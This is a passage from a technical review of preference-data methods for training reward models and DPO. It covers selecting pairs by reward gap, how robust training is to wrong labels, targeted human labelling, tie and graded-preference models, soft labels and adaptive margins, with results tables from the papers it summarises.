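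Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a data set in half at random, train a model on each half and measure its loss on the other. They do this three times and average the losses. The loss is −log σ(implicit gap), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, so the pairs with the highest loss, which they call difficult, have the lowest gaps. In extreme cases these gaps are large and negative. Models of different sizes, trained on different samples, learned the pairs in nearly the same order, so the ranking is stable.

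Including the difficult half of UltraFeedback cut the win rate by 9.4 percent across four models. Dropping that half and training on the rest from easy to hard raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5 to 28.9 percent, or from 15.1 to 27.1 percent with length controlled. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2 to 24.9 percent.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They found that the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64 percent at 3 billion parameters to 71 percent at 7 billion and 81 percent at 14 billion. They also tested whether the labels were wrong by flipping those on the most difficult 40 percent of pairs, which did not help. That rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong. If 30 percent were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70 percent wrong. Some probably were wrong,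 because the most difficult examples they print include chosen answers full of padding, which they describe as likely mislabelled.

Dropping difficult pairs can also lower a model's performance. Mistral-7B scored 30 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after ordinary DPO, but 14 percent after training on only the easiest half of the pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to missing mathematics examples and a more conversational answer format that the scoring software rejects. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs brought the score back to 29 percent.

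In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compute each pair's implicit reward gap with a Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training. They then train other models on the tenth of the pairs with the lowest gaps.

The gradient determines how far one label moves the model's parameters. For DPO, its size is proportional to σ(−gap) times how strongly the parameters affect the gap. The table compares σ(−gap) with the Fisher information at the same gap.

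| Signed gap | Weight of the label in training | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Qi and colleagues write that the weight and the entropy both peak at a gap of zero, but for the weight this is true only if no gap is negative. They call negative gaps undesirable, yet according to a footnote they rank by signed value, so the most negative gaps come first. Those labels do change the model most, but a wrong label also changes it a lot, so a large gradient doesn't show whether a label is informative or wrong. Fisher information avoids this problem because it averages over both answers the rater might give.

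The selected tenth may contain hardly any near ties. If the Llama 3 model disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap, meaning the model scores the rejected response higher. Wang and colleagues' reward models disagreed with about a quarter of labels.

Qi and colleagues report that training on their tenth of the data beat training on all of it in over 67.5 percent of cases. In their printed results, the tenth scored higher on 11 of 20 reward model scores and 7 of 8 scores for models trained with DPO. The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in percent. The preferences in SHP came from people, and those in the other three data sets came from automated scoring.

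| Data set | Accuracy, lowest gaps | Accuracy, random tenth | Accuracy, all data | Win rate, lowest gaps | Win rate, random tenth | Win rate, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

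Training on the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps beat training on a random tenth every time. This is the cleanest comparison, since both use the same number of pairs. Compared with training on the full data, the reward models did slightly worse on three of the four data sets, while the DPO models did as well or better on all four. Changing the model that computed the gaps made little difference on Skywork, where two alternatives gave accuracies of 74.9 and 75.0 percent. The method favours longer responses, but choosing the longest tenth gave only 73.0 percent, so length explains a little over a quarter of the gain over random choice.

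Pairs with the very smallest gaps look less useful. On SHP, training on the 5 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps gave 62.8 percent accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 71.1 percent with the lowest 15 percent. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the poor result, because 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3 percent accuracy.

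### A small gap according to whom?

Qi and colleagues also tested a version of Gao and colleagues' method that kept only a tenth of the data. Its length-controlled win rate was no higher than that of random selection on any of the four data sets. This is a harsh test of a method designed to keep about half the pairs, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. Both papers therefore provide evidence that the easiest pairs alone are poor training data, but they disagree about the hardest pairs.

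Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the tenth of Anthropic's data with the lowest implicit gaps. These models scored 70.5 percent on RewardBench, compared with 68.0 percent for a random tenth and 71.1 percent for the full set. A reward model trained on the lowest tenth in Wang and colleagues' ranking of Anthropic's data did worse than chance on a different test. A model that had learned reversed preferences should do badly on both tests, so most of the labels Qi and colleagues selected were probably right.

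This is possible because implicit gaps and reward model gaps measure different things. *Less is More* (2025) compared them and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative gaps according to an external reward model. The implicit gaps of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did correlate strongly with each other, so they are not just random error. Gao and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they compared their easy and difficult pairs, whose gaps overlapped heavily under both ArmoRM and GPT-4's ratings.

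Like a 50 percent prediction, an implicit gap near zero can reflect either a true tie or a difference that the language model has not yet learned. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes how two popular selection rules conflict as a result. One selects pairs with large gaps according to a reward model, and the other selects pairs with small implicit gaps. If both gaps are large, the first rule keeps the pair and the second drops it, and the reverse happens if both are small.

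The paper proposes selecting pairs by the difference between the reward model gap and the implicit gap, on a common scale. A pair with a reward model gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 0.2 ranks high, because the language model has something clear to learn. A pair with gaps of 0.2 and 0.1 ranks low. Like BALD, this rule drops true near ties but keeps pairs that only the model in training scores as near ties. *Less is More* handles the same conflict more cautiously, by giving low priority to any pair with a small gap on any one measure.

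The table sets out what each experiment measured.

| Study | Source of the gap | Can the gap be negative? | Source of the labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the same labels | Yes | Crowd workers | Reward model accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | ArmoRM | No | ArmoRM | Language model's win rate |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageReward | No | ImageReward | Image generation |
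| Gao and colleagues | DPO models trained on the other half of the data | Yes | A language model, for UltraFeedback | Language model's win rate |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate model, already preference-trained | Yes | People for SHP, automated scoring for the rest | Reward model accuracy and win rate |

Only the first three studies isolate pairs that a reward model scores as nearly equal, and their results agree fairly well. A reward model learned almost nothing from near ties alone, and language and image models learned less from them than from pairs with wider gaps, but no model ended up worse than it started. The harm that Gao and colleagues found and the benefit that Qi and colleagues found both concern pairs whose labels a DPO-trained model gives low probability, and many of those pairs are not near ties.

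### How many wrong labels training can absorb

If near-tie labels are mostly guesses, the damage depends on how robust training is to wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four preference data sets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

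With 30 percent of the preference labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy. These figures slightly overstate how well the models held up, because random guessing is already right 50 percent of the time. A model that peaked at 70 percent and kept 79 percent of that would be right about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The 79 percent came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. On UltraFeedback and on votes from Chatbot Arena, every model kept at least 92 percent.

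As in Wu's experiment with swapped labels, the flips changed the models' confidence more than their accuracy, moving predicted probabilities towards 50 percent. On UltraFeedback, the models trained on the original labels were overconfident, so flipping 30 percent of the labels reduced the calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086.

Flipping labels at random tests the effect of a constant error rate, because the flips affect easy and close pairs equally often. Raters who guess on near ties instead make their mistakes on pairs where the Bradley-Terry model already predicts a split vote. In principle, these mistakes should harm the ranking of clearly different responses less than the same number spread evenly, but Wu's experiment with reversed labels on close pairs, described in the last section, suggests the opposite.

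The training method may also matter. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trained a separate reward model and a DPO model on Anthropic's data with randomised labels, so there was nothing to learn. On clean held-out pairs, the reward model's loss stayed close to that of random guessing. The DPO model fitted the random labels, and its held-out loss rose. The paper attributes this difference partly to the size of the last layer. A reward model's last layer turns internal features into one number, while a language model's turns them into a score for every token in its vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 128,000 tokens, the reward model's last layer has 4,096 weights and the language model's has about 524 million.

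By this reasoning, guessed labels on near ties should harm DPO more than they harm reward models. But Qi and colleagues found that their low-gap pairs did relatively better with DPO. That finding is easier to reconcile with the prediction if most of those pairs had correct labels, as the results on Anthropic's data suggest.

Some AI developers avoid the problem by leaving out close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. According to Shen and colleagues, Meta's earlier report on Llama 2 found that raters agree less as responses become more similar in quality.

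Shen and colleagues' experiment gives limited support to filtering pairs by wording. They kept only pairs whose texts had a similarity score below 0.8 and compared this set with a random sample of the same size. Filtering often improved the smallest reward model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

### Asking people about the pairs a model gets wrong

A developer who can afford only a few human labels has to choose which pairs humans should label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by signed gap. Where the gap is strongly negative, GPT-4o's label is probably wrong, and the method can flip it without human review. Human labelling starts with moderately negative gaps, just above that region, and works upwards towards zero.

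The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels with high positive gaps. The method leaves out part of the middle of the ranking, where the team expects GPT-4o's labels to be only slightly better than chance and human checks not to be worth the money. The cycle then repeats.

On Anthropic's data, accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 percent when humans labelled 6 percent of the pairs. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent when humans labelled 7 percent. The team then used the reward model to relabel the whole data set and trained a language model on the result with DPO. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

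| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic's data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted human labels were far more useful than random ones, which is good evidence for asking people about hard pairs. But the gain also depended on repeating the human labels and leaving out the middle. In a separate test on Anthropic's data, the team sent the same number of pairs to people but skipped both steps. After five rounds, accuracy was 75.8 percent, practically the same as the 75.7 percent with no human labels, compared with 87.7 percent when both steps were included. A few correct labels on hard pairs apparently can't outweigh many wrong ones on similar pairs.

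RLTHF beat human labels on every pair, which is odd because its human labels came from the same data sets. Xu and colleagues suggest that people's errors and biases cluster in the same part of the ranking as GPT-4o's, so leaving out the middle removes bad labels of both kinds. If so, the method has people label pairs close to those they judge least reliably. The experiment can't confirm this, because the accuracy test treats the recorded human labels as correct. The relabelling step could also explain the result. It replaces each rater's one-off choice with a label from a single reward model, which would make the training data more consistent even if human errors were spread evenly.

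The human labels in this experiment also seem unusually predictable. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63 percent of the time. If two raters with the same tendencies agree that rarely, no model can predict either rater's choices more than about 76 percent of the time. RLTHF's reward model reached 91.8 percent accuracy after the full data set was relabelled, so its test labels were probably much cleaner than ordinary crowd judgements. The method might gain less from raters who guess on close pairs.

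## Ways to ask about and learn from near ties

A developer who suspects that raters guess on close pairs can choose different pairs, change the answer format, pay for more labels per pair or change the training loss. The right choice depends on why the raters disagree, and a remedy that suits one cause can do harm if the cause is different.

### Choosing questions people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast its owner would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve the range of possible speeds, but nobody can tell those two speeds apart.

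Bıyık and colleagues criticise volume removal, a selection rule that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. With two options, its score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average predicted chance of one answer, so it ranks pairs exactly as entropy sampling does. They prove that showing the same clip twice earns the highest possible score. They replace the rule with mutual information, the formula behind BALD, and interpret it as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. Under this rule, two identical clips score zero.

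They also subtract a penalty from each question's score and prove that the robot should stop asking when every question's penalty exceeds its score. With a penalty of 0.2 bits, for example, the robot should ask a question that scores 0.53 bits but not one that scores 0.17 bits.

In simulations, mutual information led to faster learning than volume removal on all four tasks. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. The team then tested both rules on people, 15 with simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in mixed order. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier on every task, and on the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

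The method assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't account for any extra guessing on close pairs. Suppose a gap is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, and raters make the gap-dependent errors from the earlier example, at a rate of 0.3·exp(−|Δ|). The method estimates that the question provides 0.044 bits, but it provides only 0.018. For gaps of +2 or −2, the estimate is 0.47 bits and the true value is 0.39, so the method overestimates close pairs by a larger proportion. Mu and colleagues' skill-based selection avoids some of this error by also favouring clips with different predicted returns.

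Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build the difficulty into the response model instead. They represent items as points in a space and each user as an ideal point, and the user tends to prefer the closer item. If D(A) and D(B) are the squared distances of the two items from the ideal point, then

P(A beats B) = F( [D(B) − D(A)] / [σ₀ · √(D(A)² + D(B)²)] ),

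where F is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. The numerator is the reward gap. The denominator makes the noise grow with the items' distance from what the user wants. With a logistic curve and σ₀ = 0.3, a user picks the better item 82 percent of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 2, but only 56 percent of the time when they are 10 and 11, though the gap is 1 in both cases.

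The method asks the user to compare two items on opposite sides of its best estimate of the user's ideal point, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. Items too close together are almost equally far from the user, while items too far apart are both so distant that noise outweighs the difference. For a user at distance d from the estimate, the formula predicts the clearest answer when each item is also at distance d from the estimate.

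What counts as "moderately different" depends on how much doubt remains. As the guess improves, d shrinks and the method compares closer and closer items. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it predicts firm answers however small the differences become. But a rater with a fixed threshold, like the coffee drinker in Luce's example, would eventually start guessing.

In simulations, the method matched an earlier one at very low noise and clearly beat it at σ₀ = 0.1, although Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method was not designed for their response model. On one user's recorded choices between Reddit summaries, the newer method predicted preferences about as well as a search that scored every available pair, in much less time. These experiments don't test the psychological claim that people's answers are most reliable for moderately different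 pairs.

### Letting raters skip

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten earlier robot tasks so that it needed about a twentieth as many comparisons on a new one, few enough for a person to answer. They selected pairs by ensemble disagreement. When they switched from artificial labels to people, some questions were unanswerable because the two clips often looked identical to the people judging them. Some clips differed only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints.

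They responded by adding a skip button and choosing more of the pairs at random. They also let the robot train for longer between labelling sessions, so that its behaviour had more time to change. Because they made these changes together, the results don't show how much skipping helped. In two of the tasks, people found this system's questions easier to answer than those from PEBBLE, an earlier method without the pre-trained reward model. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the pre-trained model led the robot to interact with objects, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart. The best way to get answerable questions may be to produce more varied behaviour.

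Letting raters skip a pair makes sense when they can't see a difference, because it keeps their guesses out of the data. But it also discards the fact that they found the pair hard, which Yan and colleagues showed can be informative.

### What a recorded tie adds

A tie button keeps that fact. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, raters choose an item only if it seems better by more than a threshold δ:

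P(A) = σ(Δ − δ), P(B) = σ(−Δ − δ), P(tie) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B),

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. With δ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues used for an "About Equal" button in simulations, raters call an exact tie a tie 46 percent of the time and choose each item 27 percent of the time.

A forced choice always pushes the estimated gap further in favour of the chosen item, however large that gap already is. For a recorded tie, the derivative of the log-probability is

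push = P(B) − P(A).

If the current estimate favours A, this is negative and lowers the estimate. If it favours B, it is positive. The best fit to a single recorded tie is therefore a gap of exactly zero. Squaring and averaging the pushes gives the information per label:

P(A)(1 − P(A))² + P(B)(1 − P(B))² + P(tie)(P(A) − P(B))².

The table sets δ to 1 and compares this with a form without a tie button, where the same raters toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie.

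| Reward gap Δ | Chance of a tie | Information, ties recorded | Information, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.287 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.273 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.199 | 0.110 |

The tie button nearly doubles the information because raters who see no difference no longer have to guess. If raters could perceive every difference, a forced choice at an exact tie would already give 0.25 units of information, and the button would increase that by only 15 percent.

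Allowing ties also helps to distinguish indifference from split opinion, since a forced choice would produce an even split in either case. With δ = 1, indifferent raters would record ties in about 46 percent of comparisons, while two equal camps with gaps of +3 and −3 would record them in about 10 percent.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyze what happens if a developer forces a choice and then fits the plain Bradley-Terry model. Raters who would have called a tie choose at random, which shrinks every estimated gap between scores. At δ = log 5 ≈ 1.6, the tie threshold used in most of their training runs, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.58. Discarding the ties inflates the gaps instead. At δ = 1, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.43. Under Davidson's 1970 tie model, discarding ties doesn't cause this error, because ties are proportional to the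 geometric mean of the two strengths, which leaves the odds between A and B the same as in Bradley-Terry. Whether dropping ties distorts the scores therefore depends on how people use the tie button.

Liu, Ge and Zhu first corrected for the shrinkage in Anthropic's data, which has no recorded ties. This raised DPO's test accuracy from 53 to 60 percent in a 160-million-parameter language model. They then had two larger language models mark ties in the data. One found 847 among more than 160,000 pairs, and the other found 3,553. Training with the tie model outperformed ordinary DPO when ties made up a large enough share of the training set, and the advantage grew with that share. They had no ties labelled by people, and the fourfold difference between the two models' counts suggests that the threshold for a tie depends heavily on the labeller.

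A tie button works badly when one response contains an error that raters miss. They would report a tie, and the reward model would learn that the error doesn't matter.

### Grades between a tie and a clear win

Many labelling forms already ask how much better the chosen response is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that Meta's raters graded each preference on four levels, but Llama 3's training merged the top two levels and dropped the comparisons graded at the lower two.

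They propose turning each grade into a fraction Z. "Same" becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" might become 0.75, which the instructions would define as meaning that 75 percent of people would prefer this response. The loss is

−Z · log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−Δ).

The method assumes that the grades for a pair average to the true share of the population that prefers A. Individual raters can be wrong as long as their errors cancel. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, finer grades reduce a model's capacity to fit noise in the labels.

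The effect could be large for near ties. On a pair that splits the population 55 to 45, a plain label has a variance of 0.25. If raters can also answer 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and give only the two values nearest the truth (0.5 and 0.8), the variance falls to 0.0125. One graded label would be about as precise as twenty plain ones. But this requires raters to sense that a pair is close to 55/45, and evidence from human judgements gives little reason to expect that they can.

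The experiments satisfied the assumption by design because a large reward model generated the labels. The table gives the accuracy of two smaller reward models on RewardBench, which was not in the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
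| Exact preference probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. In another experiment, the team fixed the number of training pairs and varied the share that were ties. Accuracy stayed within about two points of its no-tie level with up to 75 percent ties. When every pair was a tie, it fell to 44 percent for Llama and 49 percent for Gemma, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

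Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the meaning of each grade from the data instead of fixing it in advance. They place thresholds along the scale of reward gaps, and the chance of a grade is

σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ).

With symmetric thresholds, the probability of a tie is the same as in Rao and Kupper's model. This approach assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, but not that they know what the population thinks.

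The team used human grades on a seven-level scale from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 to compare their symmetric version with three losses that give each grade a fixed meaning. The symmetric version beat all three in 7 of the 12 combinations of language model, data set and benchmark. On RewardBench it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and its average score gap on errors was 0.5, compared with 3.8. Some of the difference in gaps may come from scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which also holds down the scores.

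Moving every training label by one level hardly changed the results, so a rater who confuses "slightly better" with "about the same" does little harm. If forced to choose between the two responses, the same rater could pick the worse one.

### Five labels on one pair, or one label on each of five

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a developer who can collect five more labels learns more about the reward model by labeling five different pairs once each than by labeling one pair five times. Let v be the variance of each pair's estimated gap. Five labels on one even pair multiply the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + 5v/4, and one label on each of five unrelated even pairs multiplies it by (1 + v/4)⁵. These factors are 2.25 and 3.05 when v is 1, and 6 and 32 when v is 4. Spreading the labels therefore matters most early in training, when v is large.

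Extra mistakes on near ties strengthen the case against collecting repeated labels on them. With the gap-dependent errors used above, five labels on an exact tie give 0.20 units of information about its gap, about as much as a single label gives at a gap of 1.

Repeating labels on the same pairs works better when pairs are expensive. If producing a pair costs as much as four labels, as it might with a physical robot, five pairs with one label each cost the same as two pairs with 17 labels between them. With v at 1, the determinant grows by a factor of 9.75 with the two pairs and 3.05 with the five.

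A developer may also need the right answer for a particular pair, for instance in a test set. Taking the majority of five labels helps less when the pair is a near tie. If each rater picks the better item 75 percent of the time, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, but if each picks it 55 percent of the time, the majority is right only 59 percent of the time.

People most often repeat labels to measure disagreement. Repeating a sample of pairs is enough for this, with some repeats going to the same rater. No amount of repetition removes a bias that raters share, such as overrating long responses.

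### Keeping the split in the label

Once a pair has several labels, a developer can train on the majority verdict or on a soft label, which is the share of raters who chose A. The majority verdict treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. With soft labels, a 3–2 vote for A becomes 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for a soft label is the average of the losses for the separate votes, so soft labels require no new assumptions about raters.

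A small gap is the only way the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement, however. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each response an average reward r and a spread s:

P(A beats B) = Φ( [r(A) − r(B)] / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with independent impressions. It suits preferences that vary between people or occasions, but comparisons alone leave the scale open. A 60 percent vote fits an average difference of 0.36 with spreads of 1, and also a difference of 1.07 with spreads of 3.

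Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also asking whether each response, judged on its own, clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. A response with an 84 percent chance of clearing the low bar and a 16 percent chance of clearing the high one has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. With chances of 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2. The model learns these chances from the judgements on many responses, along with the soft labels.

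The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 3 billion parameters. A DeepSeek model supplied the extra judgements.

| Method | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Average and spread, no bars | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
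| Average and spread, two bars | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four columns. The two bars produced large gains on RewardBench but made little difference on PPE-P, a second benchmark. Learning a spread without the bars didn't help.

These results don't show that modelling disagreement helped, because the extra judgements also gave the reward model a stronger system's judgement of each response, which the Bradley-Terry models didn't have. Each response also got a single score, which roughly measures how good it is but not how much people differ over it.

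The spread did help in choosing among responses. When Fang and colleagues ranked responses by a low quantile of the reward, such as r − 0.84s for the 20th percentile, a separate reward model scored their choices higher. This penalty on spread favours safe answers. If two groups disagree, it tends to select a response that neither dislikes much, which may not be what the developer wants.

### Asking for more from strong preferences

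A margin makes the training loss demand a larger score gap for some labels than for others:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Llama 2's developers tried setting the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues took their margins from an ensemble of reward models. With both methods, near ties keep their labels, but the model doesn't have to score the two responses far apart. Afsharrad and colleagues object that no account of how raters choose grades leads to Llama 2's numbers.

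Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, get the margins from another kind of comparison:

1. The developer takes two comparisons that already have labels.
2. An annotator says which of the two preferences is stronger.
3. Training raises the score gap of the stronger preference, using the current gap of the weaker one as the margin m.

The weaker preference's gap only sets the margin. Training on this example doesn't change that gap, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The method assumes that people can compare the strength of two preferences more reliably than they can grade each one. They also have to read four responses instead of two, and when both pairs are near ties, it is hard to judge which preference is stronger.

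Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of pairing the preferences. With random pairing and an annotator who is always right, the weakest tenth of preferences supplies only 1 percent of the training examples that raise a gap, and the strongest tenth supplies 19 percent. The other method compares each preference with weaker ones, so that every preference supplies an equal share. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, using preference strengths taken from UltraFeedback's scores.

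| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | n/a |
| Margins taken directly from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Strength comparisons, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Strength comparisons, equal shares | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Equal shares produced a model that predicted labels much better than the one trained with random pairing, especially on weak preferences, but wrote worse answers. Labelling more near ties correctly can evidently be the wrong goal for a developer who wants better answers. The strength judgements may not explain the model's accuracy, because it rose slightly when the team replaced them with coin tosses.

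When GPT-4.1 judged the strength of preferences in a set of 5,000, random pairing had a win rate of 62.2 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for margins taken from the scores. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the scores 75 percent of the time. The experiments did not use human annotators.

Margins and soft labels change how much the model learns from a label, but they don't detect wrong labels. Xu and colleagues' flipping model is designed to detect them, though it assumes that a few features of the pair predict labeling mistakes.

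### Matching the remedy to the cause

A developer can look for the cause of noise in near-tie comparisons on a small sample before paying for a large data set. They can add a tie button, repeat some questions with the order of the responses swapped, and give some raters more time.

| Cause of the even split | Signs in a small sample | What helps | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Many ties, and answers that change when the same rater sees the pair again | Recording ties, with a fractional label or a tie model | Forcing a choice, or buying more votes on the pair |
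| Split opinion | Few ties, strong grades on both sides, and raters who repeat their answers | Several raters per pair, soft labels, and rewards with a spread | Majority votes, or treating the pair as a tie |
| A difference that is hard to see | Votes that move towards one item when raters get more time or expertise | More distinct pairs, a skip button, and better-informed raters | Recording "can't tell" as a tie |
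| Shared bias | Votes that follow position, length or formatting | Swapping the order, and checking a sample against a standard other than the votes | More labels from the same kind of rater |
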